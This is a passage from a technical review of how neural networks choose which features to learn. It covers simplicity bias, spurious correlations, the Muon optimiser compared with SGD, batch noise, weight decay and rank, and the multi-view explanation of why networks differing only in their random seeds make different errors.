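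The projection has to take the structure of the weight matrices into account. When Yunis treated each gradient as one long list of numbers and made it perpendicular to the earlier ones, the networks still ignored the photographs. Two long lists can easily be perpendicular without representing different features. Muon, an optimiser that increases weaker directions' share of each update, also failed to make the network use the photographs.

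The method did not carry over to larger image networks. Yunis trained groups of ten ResNet-18 networks on small versions of the ImageNet photographs, then fitted a linear probe to each group's combined activations for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100:

| Networks | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten, differing only in their random seeds | 29.8% |
| Ten, each with earlier networks' directions blocked | 30.4% |
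| Ten, each penalised for similarity to earlier networks | 35.7% |

Blocking added almost nothing to the variety that random seeds already provide. According to Yunis, this is because a large network can represent the same feature in a perpendicular direction, for example by using different hidden units. The similarity penalty avoids this problem because it compares which images the networks represent similarly, regardless of the units involved. However, the penalty did not improve language models.

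### Learned but barely used

A network's hidden layers can learn a feature that its output doesn't use. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found this in several standard tests in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. In the Waterbirds data set, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird against land or a landbird against water.

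They trained a network in the usual way, discarded its last layer and fitted a new one on a small data set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. All the earlier layers stayed fixed. They did the same for CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1% of the training images show blond men. The table gives accuracy on the group with the most errors, and the average over groups weighted by how common they are in training:

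| Data set | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The new layer could only recombine existing activations, so those activations must already have contained information about the bird and the hair colour. But these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned to recognise birds during that pretraining.

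In a second set of experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks from scratch on images like those in MNIST-CIFAR. They varied how often the digit matched the label, while the bottom half of the image always determined the label. When the digit matched in 95% or 99% of training images, a linear probe on the last hidden layer identified the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained on the photographs alone. At 100%, the probe still worked well when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck. This finding limits the scope of Shah and colleagues' result without contradicting it, because their networks had a perfectly reliable simple feature and a much harder alternative.

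Gradient starvation helps explain why 1% of exceptions makes such a difference. A network that uses only the digit gets these examples wrong with high confidence, so their gradients stay large after the other examples' gradients have faded, and they keep pushing the network to learn the photograph. Exceptions are not always enough, though. Shah and colleagues' networks memorised them when the alternative was to learn a seven-interval slab.

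Retraining the last layer requires examples in which the correlation does not hold, so someone has to know which feature is spurious. It also cannot fully replace learning different features. On images whose shape and texture point to different classes, a standard ImageNet network classifies by shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their natural textures raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

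### Learning features that are unrelated to the label

Networks also learn features that have no value for predicting the label, even though simplicity bias might suggest that they learn as little as they can. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved this for two-layer ReLU networks in *Feature Contamination*. In their model, each input combines core features, which determine the label, with background features, which are independent of it. All the features are at right angles to each other.

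A ReLU unit has a gradient only on inputs that activate it. For a unit whose output counts towards class $+1$, the pull towards a background feature with strength $z_j$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\;\mathbb{1}[w\cdot x\ge 0]\;z_j\,\big].$$

Suppose the background has average strength 0.5 in both classes, and the unit is active on 90% of inputs in class $+1$ and 10% of those in class $-1$, regardless of the background. If the classes are equally common, the expression is $0.5\times0.5\times(0.9-0.1)=0.2$, so gradient descent adds the background to the unit's weight vector. A linear network has no indicator, so the contributions of the two classes cancel.

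Training makes the units increasingly selective for one class, so the ReLU network picks up the background as it learns the core features. This does no harm while the background stays the same. Zhang and colleagues then change the sign of the background features, so that their strengths lie between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1. The new background lowers the units' inputs and can switch them off, which also removes the core features from the output. They prove that the error measure approaches zero on the training distribution but stays large after the shift. A complete change of sign is a severe shift, and the proof does not extend to deep networks.

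The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal activations of CLIP, which was pretrained on images and their captions and is unusually robust to distribution shifts. The new networks were about as accurate as CLIP on familiar kinds of images, but on the shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Training on good features as targets was evidently not enough to match CLIP, though this does not establish that contamination caused the remaining gap. In another experiment, adding red borders unrelated to the labels to the training images visibly changed the colours in the features that a deep network learned.

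### When more data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which feature a network will use from the amount of training data. They compare training to compressing the labels of $N$ examples. The compressed file has to contain a model $p$, which takes $L(p)$ bits, and the information needed to correct the model's predictions. The expected total is

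$$L(p)+N\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(y\mid x)\big].$$

A simple feature keeps the first term small. A more predictive feature saves bits on every label, so its advantage grows with $N$. Here is the calculation with invented numbers for a digit-recognition task in which colour is a shortcut, shape is the real feature, and small watermarks give additional clues:

| Feature used | Bits for the model | Bits per label | Total, $N=1{,}000$ | Total, $N=20{,}000$ | Total, $N=100{,}000$ |
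|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 500 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10,500 | 50,500 |
| Shape | 2,000 | 0.2 | 2,200 | 6,000 | 22,000 |
| Shape and watermark | 8,000 | 0.1 | 8,100 | 10,000 | 18,000 |

With up to 5,000 training examples, the shortest description uses colour. Between 5,000 and 60,000 it uses shape, and beyond that it uses the watermark. If colours and watermarks change in new data, the network is reliable only when trained on 5,000 to 60,000 examples. Adding data first shifts the network from the colour shortcut to shape, and later to complex clues that are specific to the training environment.

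Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of this kind. They estimated $L(p)$ by training networks on a single feature with increasing amounts of data and adding up the extra loss on new examples before the network had fully learned the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across many versions of the task. Noisier colours made networks switch to shape earlier, and a larger collection of watermarks made them switch away from watermarks later. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change.

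This is good evidence that features compete in the way the theory describes, but the theory does not explain why some features are harder to learn, because their difficulty is measured and used as an input. The theory also assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features. Shah and colleagues' noisy coordinate would be a demanding test. Relying on it adds about 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits for their 40,000 examples, so the theory fits their result only if the slab features take at least 4,000 more bits to describe than the noisy coordinate.

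Under a distribution shift, simplicity bias helps when the simple feature still predicts the label and the ignored features do not. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can prevent overfitting in this case. The bias does harm when the simple feature stops predicting the label, as wheels do for a camera facing oncoming traffic.

More training data of the same kind can correct this only if the simple feature sometimes predicts the wrong label. In MNIST-CIFAR the digit always predicts the right one, so the longer description needed to use the photograph would never be offset by fewer errors, however many images the training set contained. The label could also refer to either the digit or the vehicle, and only images in which the two disagree can show which is intended. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, one such image in a hundred was enough for the hidden layers to learn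 the vehicle.

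## Does the choice of optimiser change which features are learned?

Under gradient descent, a network learns a feature at a speed that depends on the size of the feature's gradient. A strong feature can therefore hold back a weak one by shrinking its gradient. An optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can rescale the gradient first. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, rescales it so that each step is equally large in every direction the gradient contains. It trains networks quickly, and developers have used it for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4.

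### Equal steps in every direction

Muon treats each weight matrix $W$ as a whole. It keeps a decaying sum $G$ of past gradients, splits it by singular value decomposition, and leaves out the singular values:

$$G\leftarrow\mu G+\nabla L(W),\qquad G=USV^{\top},\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^{\top}.$$

The matrix $S$ holds the singular values, so dropping it sets them all to 1. Computing an exact decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates $UV^{\top}$. Theorists usually study spectral gradient descent, an idealised version that uses the exact decomposition and no running sum ($\mu=0$).

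In the earlier example with cats and dogs, a single-layer network that starts at zero would take its first step along $\Sigma$ under gradient descent. Spectral gradient descent replaces that matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The step on the left mostly raises both the "cat" and "dog" scores for ears of any kind. The step on the right raises the "cat" score for pointed ears and the "dog" score for floppy ones.

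In the two-layer version, the spectral method raises both weights of a component at rate 1 until the component is complete. Starting from almost zero, this gives

$$u(t)=\min(t^2,\,s).$$

Both components reach 1 at $t=1$, when the weak one is fully learned, and the strong one reaches 4 at $t=2$. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) contrasts these times, which are proportional to $\sqrt s$, with those of gradient descent, which are proportional to $1/s$. The long plateaus also disappear, because near a saddle point the spectral method scales the missing component's tiny gradient up to full size.

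The spectral method also amplifies errors once the network has learned a component, because what remains of that component's gradient is mostly noise. In simulations by Dragutinović and colleagues, the method turned this noise into full-size steps that made the weights oscillate.

### When the weak feature is the useful one

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, argue that learning all components evenly improves generalisation. They trained a small network on coloured handwritten digits, with each digit in its usual colour in 99% of the training images. Colour corresponds to the strongest components of these images, and digit shape to weaker ones. Muon and two comparison optimisers all became nearly perfect on digits in their usual colour, but Muon did better on digits in the other colour, especially early in training. Muon also did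 better on the rare classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the common classes had 20 times as many images.

Their theory uses a single-layer linear model in which each class contributes one component, and more common classes contribute stronger ones. With three classes that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, and the noise level from one of their simulations, the weight for the most common class should end at 0.80 and the weight for the rarest at 0.62. When gradient descent has brought the most common class's weight to 0.6, the rarest class's weight is only at 0.32, while the spectral method brings both to 0.6 at the same time. If training continues, both methods reach the same solution, so in this model the spectral method's advantage depends on stopping early. The advantage also depends on how error is measured, because errors on a rare class add little to the ordinary test error.

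A more serious limitation is that the theory assumes unlimited data. With limited data, some of the weak components are noise. In the example from Lampinen and Ganguli's model, gradient descent could stop after learning the true component (strength 4.25) but before learning much of the noise (strengths up to 2). Full-batch spectral gradient descent on a two-layer network would finish learning all the noise components by $t=1.41$ and the true one only at $t=2.06$, so stopping early could not separate them.

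Dragutinović and colleagues showed that the better optimiser depends on the data. They added one bright pixel to every handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the class, so both the pixel and the handwriting revealed the label. After training a small convolutional network, they tested it on plain digits and on digits with another class's pixel. The network trained with SGD relied mainly on the handwriting for much longer than the one trained with Muon. At the end of training, when tested on digits with the wrong pixel, the SGD network predicted the handwritten digit more often than the class indicated by the pixel, while the Muon network did the opposite.

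Linear probes found both features in the last hidden layer of both networks. The optimiser therefore changed how much the output relied on each feature, but not which features the network contained.

With a dim pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on plain digits than Muon, but making the pixel brighter reversed the ranking. A lone pixel is a much simpler rule than the shape of a digit, so SGD's tendency to learn the handwriting is hard to explain by simplicity in the everyday sense. It fits better with the theory of linear networks, in which the network learns the stronger feature in the data first.

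The comparison used the best accuracy on plain digits at any point in training. Someone who didn't know about the pixel would have no plain digits to help them choose when to stop training.

Learning features evenly also does not push a network to use a feature it never needs to fit the training labels. This may be why Muon did not make networks use the photographs in Yunis's MNIST-CIFAR test.

### Sharing or memorising

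Dragutinović and colleagues also tested whether a network learns to treat several equivalent tasks as one. Their routing task, a toy version of handling text, images and sound in one model, has seven input domains and seven output domains. Each input domain represents the numbers 1 to 4 by its own four vectors, and the network has to turn each number into a fixed output vector, whichever domains are involved. Each input domain has its own linear encoder, each output domain has its own linear decoder, and all of them share one 64-by-64 matrix between the encoders and decoders.

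Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of domains. Networks trained with SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted these pairs perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right outputs for the 35 unseen pairs. Its shared matrix had a rank of about 4, the dimension of the underlying task, while the spectral method's matrix had a much higher effective rank.

The explanation is that a representation used by many pairs receives the sum of their gradients, while one used by a single pair receives only that pair's gradient. Under gradient descent, the shared representation therefore grows exponentially faster and fits the data first. The spectral method discards the size of the gradient, which removes this advantage.

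A similar difference appears in transformers. Dragutinović and colleagues proved that in simplified self-attention, where gradient descent learns one head at a time, spectral gradient descent learns all heads at once. The proof assumes that the heads already line up with the directions of the data at the start. They then used SGD and Muon to train two-layer transformers, with two heads per layer, to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. With steps of 2, for example, a sequence runs 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. The networks were trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested on steps of −2. The SGD network predicted the unseen sequences nearly as well as those with steps of 2, but the Muon network predicted them poorly.

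This result is fragile, although SGD kept its advantage when the networks had three or four heads per layer and when the missing step was −1. Networks trained with either optimiser failed to generalise when Dragutinović and colleagues replaced the squared loss with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation (which rescales the activations), or added fully connected layers between the attention layers. Language models normally use all three. So although the experiment is good evidence that the choice of optimiser can determine whether a network finds a shared rule, it is weak evidence that Muon harms language models.

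The order in which the weights start to learn also mattered. Adam, another common optimiser, and its variant AdamW both failed the test. AdamW did better when the experimenters gradually switched on the weights of the first head, then those of the second, although success varied greatly with the learning rate. Introducing the training sequences in stages did not improve results with Muon.

### Small batches restore the order

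The theory of spectral gradient descent assumes that each step uses the whole training set, but in practice Muon uses a batch at each step. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, found that the noise from small batches can make Muon return to learning components one by one.

For a component with remaining error $e=s-u$, the full-batch method uses only the sign of $e$. Suppose that a small batch adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\tau$. The sign is then sometimes wrong, and more often when $e$ is small. Its average is

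$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sign}(e+\xi)\big]=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{e}{\sqrt2\,\tau}\right)\approx\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\frac e\tau ,$$

where erf is the error function and the approximation holds for large $\tau$.

| Noise $\tau$ | Average sign for $e=4$ | Average sign for $e=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the average step is again about four times as large for the component with four times the error. Noise does not have this effect on gradient descent, where it averages out of the step.

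Jacobs and Burkholz assume that the noise variance is proportional to the loss. For strong noise, they derive the growth rate $\sqrt u\,(s-u)$, in suitable units of time. Starting near zero, the component of strength 4 is half-learned at time 0.88 and the component of strength 1 at time 1.76. The stronger component is again learned first, but without the long delay that the factor $u$ causes under gradient descent. The delay grows with the number of layers. It was also more pronounced in their experiment with a two-layer linear network and one example per step than in the theory, possibly because real batch noise is concentrated in a few directions.

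The noise can also change the final solution. In one test, a linear network with 20 layers, each with one weight per input, was trained on 40 examples to recover 100 coefficients, of which only five were non-zero. Muon's update reduces to the sign of each gradient in such a network. Full-batch training fitted the data with many small, wrong coefficients, while training on one example per step recovered the correct five. Adding artificial noise to the full-batch gradient worked equally well.

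For larger networks, Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, which counts the singular values of a weight matrix but gives small ones less weight. It is 2 for two equal singular values and about 1.65 for values of 4 and 1. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave lower effective ranks, and large batches tended to reduce validation accuracy. They also trained a language model with 162 million weights on 3.2 billion tokens (pieces of text):

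| Batch size | Learning rate | Total effective rank | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Base | 42,928 | 40.79% |
| 1,024 | Base | 43,182 | 40.18% |
| 1,024 | 4 × base | 43,048 | 40.78% |

The ranks differ by less than 1%, and the first and last rows have nearly the same accuracy despite their different ranks. Runs with the larger batch also took only a quarter as many steps, which could have affected both measurements. The case that batch noise simplifies what a network learns is therefore much weaker for language models than for linear networks.

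Ordinary batch noise does not always keep the spectral method from failing either. It memorised the routing task with only 14 examples per step, and Muon failed the circle test with 512 sequences per step. Jacobs and Burkholz did not repeat either test with smaller batches.

### Large first steps

An older explanation of why a large initial learning rate helps also involves gradient noise. Image classifiers often generalise better if training starts with large steps and reduces them later, even though small steps give better results at first. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, constructed data in which the order of learning explains this.

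The examples contain two kinds of pattern. In the first, a straight boundary can separate the classes, but there is so much noise that learning the pattern well takes many examples. The second has almost no noise and is easy to memorise, but its classes lie along nearly identical directions that no straight boundary can separate. A fifth of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, a fifth contain only the easily memorised one, and the rest contain both.

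With small steps, the network quickly memorises the second pattern. Examples with both patterns then have little gradient left, so the network learns the noisy pattern from only 20% of the data. With large steps, noise in the weights blurs the fine distinctions that memorisation needs, so the network first learns the noisy pattern, from 80% of the data, and learns the second pattern once the steps shrink.

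Li and colleagues call the memorisable pattern "easy-to-generalize" because it holds on new data and can be learned from a few examples. It causes harm when a network learns it too early. They proved this for a two-layer ReLU network with artificial Gaussian noise in its updates, then added a small, easily memorised patch to CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained with small steps relied on the patch early and became less accurate on images without it, while networks trained with large initial steps ignored it until the learning rate fell.

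Later evidence on the learning rate is mixed. In the language model of Jacobs and Burkholz, raising the learning rate fourfold at the larger batch size lowered the effective rank and raised accuracy, as the noise explanation predicts. But larger steps also let a short run make more progress, which alone could explain the accuracy gain. In their small linear network, changing Muon's learning rate barely altered the order of learning.

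### Weight decay and rank

Weight decay can remove a feature altogether. In the two-layer linear network, it adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss for each component. With $a=b$ this equals $\lambda u$, and the best value of $u$ moves from $s$ to

$$u=\max(s-\lambda,\,0).$$

With $\lambda=1$, the component of strength 4 shrinks to 3 and the component of strength 1 vanishes. In a single layer the same penalty would shrink them to 2 and 0.5, and no finite penalty would remove either.

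Yunis found the corresponding pattern in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. More weight decay led to lower effective rank in all four, and too much made the weights collapse. Moderate amounts could improve validation performance. In two examples of grokking, the late fall in validation loss coincided with a fall in rank, and neither fall happened without enough weight decay.

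Low rank has other causes besides weight decay. Networks trained without it on true labels still ended with lower ranks in their middle layers than networks trained on random labels. And in the circle test, adding weight decay to Muon did not help the transformer generalise. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that it constrained both heads equally, whereas the task needed one head to do most of the computation.

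Low rank often accompanies good generalisation, but it is weak evidence that the network has kept the right features. In the cat and dog example, weight decay with $\lambda=1$ reduces the rank from 2 to 1 by removing the only component that distinguishes cats from dogs.

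## Why do identical networks learn different features?

Two networks with the same architecture, training images and optimiser but different random seeds will have almost identical test accuracies, yet they get different images wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of the image classifier ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, and the accuracies averaged 71.66% with a standard deviation of 0.43 points.

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) measured how often pairs of trained networks give different labels to the same test image. If each network has a test error of $\epsilon$, the disagreement can be anywhere from 0 to $2\epsilon$. For pairs that differed only in their seeds, the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement. For example, two networks might each mislabel 10% of the images and disagree on 8%. If they always choose the same label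 when both are wrong, they are both wrong on 6% of the images, and each is wrong alone on another 4%.

Pairs of networks disagreed about as much when only their initial weights differed as when only the order of the images differed. Pairs trained on separate halves of the data disagreed only slightly more, relative to their test error, so training on the same images does surprisingly little to make two networks err alike.

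### Two features for every class

Allen-Zhu and Li explain the different errors with their multi-view theory. In their simplest example, features $v_1$ and $v_2$ indicate class 1, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ indicate class 2. Of the examples in class 1, 80% contain both $v_1$ and $v_2$ at strength 1, 10% contain only $v_1$, and 10% contain only $v_2$. Every example also contains one of the other class's features at strength 0.1. Class 2 mirrors class 1.

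Gradient descent quickly learns one feature for each class, say $v_1$ and $v_3$. These are enough to classify 90% of the training examples, whose gradients then fade. The network fits the remaining 10% by memorising their noise, so its training accuracy reaches 100%. On new examples from class 1, the memorised noise does not help:

| The example contains | Share of class 1 | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 |
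|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 80% | 1 | 0.1 or 0 |
| Only $v_1$ | 10% | 1 | 0.1 or 0 |
| Only $v_2$ | 10% | 0 | 0.1 or 0 |

In the last row, the network either scores the wrong class higher or detects no evidence for either class. Counting both cases as errors gives a test accuracy of 90%. With another seed, the network might learn $v_2$ instead of $v_1$. It would then have the same accuracy but fail on the examples that contain only $v_1$.

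Here the two features are equally useful, unlike the noisy and memorisable patterns in Li, Wei and Ma's theory of learning rates. Because the data favours neither feature, the random initial weights can determine which one the network learns.

### The formal model

The general version has $k$ classes with two features each, and uses the perpendicular feature vectors and patch-based images described earlier. An image has $P=k^2$ patches, and each feature in it occupies a small, fixed number of them. A patch with feature $v$ has the form

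$$x_p=z_p\,v+\sum_{v'}\alpha_{p,v'}\,v'+\xi_p.$$

Here $z_p$ is the feature's strength and $\xi_p$ is random noise. The middle term is feature noise, made up of faint traces of all the features, each with a strength between 0 and $\gamma=k^{-1.5}$. Patches without a feature contain only the last two terms.

In a multi-view image, both features of the correct class have a total strength of at least 1. In a single-view image, only one does, and the other is much weaker. Both kinds may also contain weaker features of other classes. A share $\mu$ of all images is single-view.

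The learner is a two-layer convolutional network whose score for class $i$ is

$$F_i(X)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\widetilde{\mathrm{ReLU}}(w_{i,r}\cdot x_p).$$

Each class has its own $m$ hidden units, and each unit examines every patch. The smoothed ReLU is zero for negative inputs and very flat just above zero:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{ReLU}}(z)=\begin{cases}0 & z\le 0\\[2pt] z^4/(4\varrho^3) & 0\le z\le\varrho\\[2pt] z-\tfrac34\varrho & z\ge\varrho.\end{cases}$$

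The flat part filters out the feature noise. With $k=100$ there are 10,000 patches, and traces of up to 0.001 in each can add up to 10, which would outweigh a feature of strength 1 in a linear classifier. With $\varrho=0.1$, a unit aligned with the feature outputs 0.925 for a patch of strength 1, while its outputs for all 10,000 traces add up to less than 0.00001.

Allen-Zhu and Li's Theorem 1 describes a single network trained by gradient descent from random weights. If $k$ is large enough and the learning rate small enough, then with probability close to 1 the network classifies every training image correctly, and

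$$0.49\,\mu\;\le\;\text{test error}\;\le\;0.51\,\mu.$$

For almost every class, the network learns one feature and misses the other, so it misclassifies about half of the single-view images. The seed affects which images the network gets wrong but has little effect on how many, so the error rate falls in a narrow range. The network has enough capacity to learn both features, since two hidden units per class would be enough to detect every feature and it has more than two. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that averaging the outputs of several such networks removes nearly all of this error.

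The theory predicts how often two networks disagree. For about half of the classes, they learn the same feature and fail on the same images. For the rest, they learn different features and fail on different images. Exactly one of the two networks is therefore wrong on about $\mu/2$ of all images, which equals each network's test error. If networks that are both wrong choose the same label, this is also the fraction of images on which they disagree, and it is at the edge of the range that Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues measured.

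### How a small lead decides the outcome

Let $a=w\cdot v$ be the alignment between a hidden unit and a feature. While $a$ is small, the unit's response is proportional to $a^4$, and the derivative of $a^4$ is proportional to $a^3$. Gradient descent therefore increases the alignment at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt}=S\,a^3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a(t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/a_0^2-2St}}.$$

The number $S$ is larger for features that are stronger or more common in the training data, and $a_0$ is the initial alignment. The solution becomes infinite at $t=1/(2Sa_0^2)$. Suppose two features have the same $S$, and their initial alignments are 1.0 and 0.9 in some small unit. When the first becomes infinite, the second has reached only about 2.1.

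Real alignments do not become infinite, because the smoothed ReLU is linear above $\varrho$. But by the time the leading feature reaches that point, the other has barely grown. The size of the gap depends on the growth law:

| Growth rate | Second alignment (started at 0.9) when the first (started at 1.0) reaches 100 |
|---|---|
| Constant | 99.9 |
| Proportional to $a$ | 90 |
| Proportional to $a^2$ | 8.3 |
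| Proportional to $a^3$ | 2.1 |

A weaker feature can still win if its initial alignment is high enough. The feature with the larger value of $S\,a_0^2$ wins, and $S$ grows with the fourth power of the feature's strength. A feature that is 10% stronger has an $S$ about 46% larger, so the weaker feature needs an initial alignment 21% higher to win. Each class has many hidden units, but for each feature only the unit that happens to be best aligned with it matters. With 100 units per class, the weaker feature would still win about one time in five.

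Once the winning feature has fitted most of the images, only the single-view images without it still have large gradients. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that there are too few of these to teach the second feature, so the network memorises them. At their example training set size, each class has about $k^{0.2}$ single-view images, or between two and three for $k=100$. Memorisation is less likely when there are more exceptions, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with digits and vehicles.

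### Evidence from trained networks

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for signs of this in ten ResNet-34 networks that differed only in their random seeds. They made heatmaps of several car photographs to show which parts of each image contributed most to a network's output. Different networks relied on different parts of the same car, as the theory predicts, but a few selected pictures cannot show how often this happens.

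A second experiment tested whether real images contain several sufficient features. Allen-Zhu and Li took a trained ResNet, froze its first block of layers and used that block's output channels as the input for new networks. Each channel is a map that records where in the image a particular pattern occurs. They then split the channels into eight groups and trained one new network on each group. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-100 for three networks of increasing width:

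| Input channels | One network, all channels | One network, an eighth of the channels | Eight networks averaged, all channels each | Eight networks averaged, a different eighth each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76.09% | 70.84% | 80.33% | 78.75% |
| 64 | 79.10% | 76.88% | 82.64% | 82.24% |
| 160 | 81.23% | 80.12% | 84.05% | 83.51% |

In the widest network, removing seven eighths of the channels reduced performance by only about one percentage point. Averaging the eight networks recovered most of the lost performance, even at the narrowest width, where each network received four channels.

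In a variation where the input came from a later block with 64 channels, eight networks that each received a different eighth of the channels reached 78.20% together. They reached only 72.90% when every network instead received eight channels, each made by averaging eight of the original ones. Single networks did about equally well in both cases (69.21% and 68.85%), which suggests that the advantage came from giving each network different information.

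These results are good evidence that the channels carry overlapping information about the label. The theory also requires that a network with access to all the channels ignores most of them, which these results do not show.

### Shared and rare features

The heatmaps cover a few images, whereas the interaction tensor compares features across a whole test set. Jiang and colleagues constructed it from the clusters of correlated components described earlier, in which each cluster counts as one feature. They also set a threshold for how strongly a component must respond to an image before the image counts as containing that feature. The tensor is a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones:

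$$\Omega_{mnt}=1\ \text{ if network } m \text{ has feature } t \text{ and image } n \text{ contains it.}$$

Adding up the entries in different directions shows how many images contain a feature, how many networks have learned it, and how many features two networks share.

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to 20 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each network contributed 50 components, and the 1,000 components formed 680 clusters. The count could have ranged from 50, if the networks agreed completely, to 1,000, if they had nothing in common. By this count most features are not widely shared, although the number of clusters depends on the correlation threshold. The networks differed in their training data as well as their seeds. Each trained on a random 45,000 of the 50,000 images, so any two had about 90% of their training images in common.

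A few features occurred in very many images, and most occurred in few. The more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. The growth argument could explain this, because $S$ is larger for common features. If one feature occurs in half as many images as another of equal strength, its initial alignment must be 41% higher for it to be learned instead.

Pairs of networks with many features in common tended to make the same errors. Pairs with few features in common varied much more in how many errors they shared. This correlation supports a link between features and errors, but other differences between the networks could affect both.

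Jiang and colleagues proposed a model of their own, with two kinds of images. "Dominant" images contain a few common features, and "rare" images contain many uncommon ones. A network learns a limited number of features, chosen at random with a preference for common ones. It classifies an image correctly if it knows at least one of the image's features, and guesses otherwise. With the settings they use as a starting point, a network knows 7 of the 20 common features of a class and 3 of the 180 rare ones. A dominant image contains 5 common features, so the chance that the network knows none of them is

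$$\binom{13}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5}\approx0.08.$$

For a rare image, which contains 10 rare features, the chance is about 0.84, so most errors fall on rare images. The model describes what networks learn but does not derive it from gradient descent. The multi-view theory provides a mechanism but has only two features per class.

One of their findings seems to contradict the multi-view theory, which says that images with all the features of their class are the easiest to classify. On CIFAR-10, the images that the 20 networks classified with high confidence had fewer features than the others. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, repeated the analysis on CIFAR-100. They also found a long tail, but the images classified with high confidence had more features. They suggest that one feature may be enough to recognise a car, while telling a beaver from an otter takes several.

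Neither result is a clean test of the multi-view theory, because the theory's prediction is only about features of the correct class, while the tensor counts every feature in an image, including those that indicate other classes. A blurry animal that looks partly like a cat and partly like a dog could contain many features and still be hard to classify.

### Different weights or different features?

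Yunis compared the strongest singular directions of the weight matrices in trained image, speech and text networks. Networks that started from different random weights did not share these directions, even when they processed the data in the same order. Networks that shared the early part of their training and then continued separately did share them, if the split came late enough.

This evidence needs care because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Suppose one network detects wheels with its first unit and another with its second. Yunis's measure multiplies the agreement between the input patterns by the agreement between the units that respond to them:

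$$\big|(u\cdot u')\,(v\cdot v')\big|.$$

The input patterns $v$ and $v'$ match perfectly in this example, but $u=(1,0)$ and $u'=(0,1)$ are at right angles, so the measure is zero. According to Yunis, other work found that reordering the units to match two networks also aligns their strongest singular directions. Some of the difference between separately trained networks is therefore only in how their units are numbered. Numbering can't explain all of it, because reordering a network's units doesn't change its outputs, and the outputs of real networks differ.

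The experiments with a shared start suggest that networks settle on their main directions early in training, as the growth argument would predict. They also help explain why Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that changing only the order of the images produced nearly as much disagreement as changing the initial weights. If two features start at nearly the same strength, the first few batches could determine which one becomes stronger. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem does not cover this effect, because its proof uses the whole training set at every step, so two networks with the same initial weights would end up identical.

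### How much depends on the assumptions

The features need not be exactly orthogonal, but the result would change if they overlapped strongly. Suppose the dot product of $v_1$ and $v_2$ were 0.5 instead of 0. With $\varrho=0.1$, a unit aligned with $v_1$ would respond with 0.425 to an image that contained only $v_2$. That is more than the response to a trace of another class at strength 0.1, so the network would classify the image correctly without having learned $v_2$.

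The smoothed ReLU is more important, because the proof needs a response that grows at least as fast as the cube of the alignment. With an ordinary ReLU, alignment in a two-layer network with fixed output weights grows at a constant rate, so a small lead would not determine which feature the network learns. Depth may have the same effect as the smoothing. In a chain of four layers with one weight $a$ each, the output is proportional to $a^4$ and the gradient of each weight to $a^3$. This argument is rough, though, and the theorem does not cover deep networks.

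The theorem also requires a very large number of classes. In the main version, the weaker feature of a single-view image has strength $k^{-0.01}$, which is 0.95 for 100 classes and falls to 0.1 only for $10^{100}$ classes. Allen-Zhu and Li chose this value for convenience and allow a wider range of parameters in the full proof. The theorem shows that the mechanism is possible, but it doesn't predict the error of a particular network.

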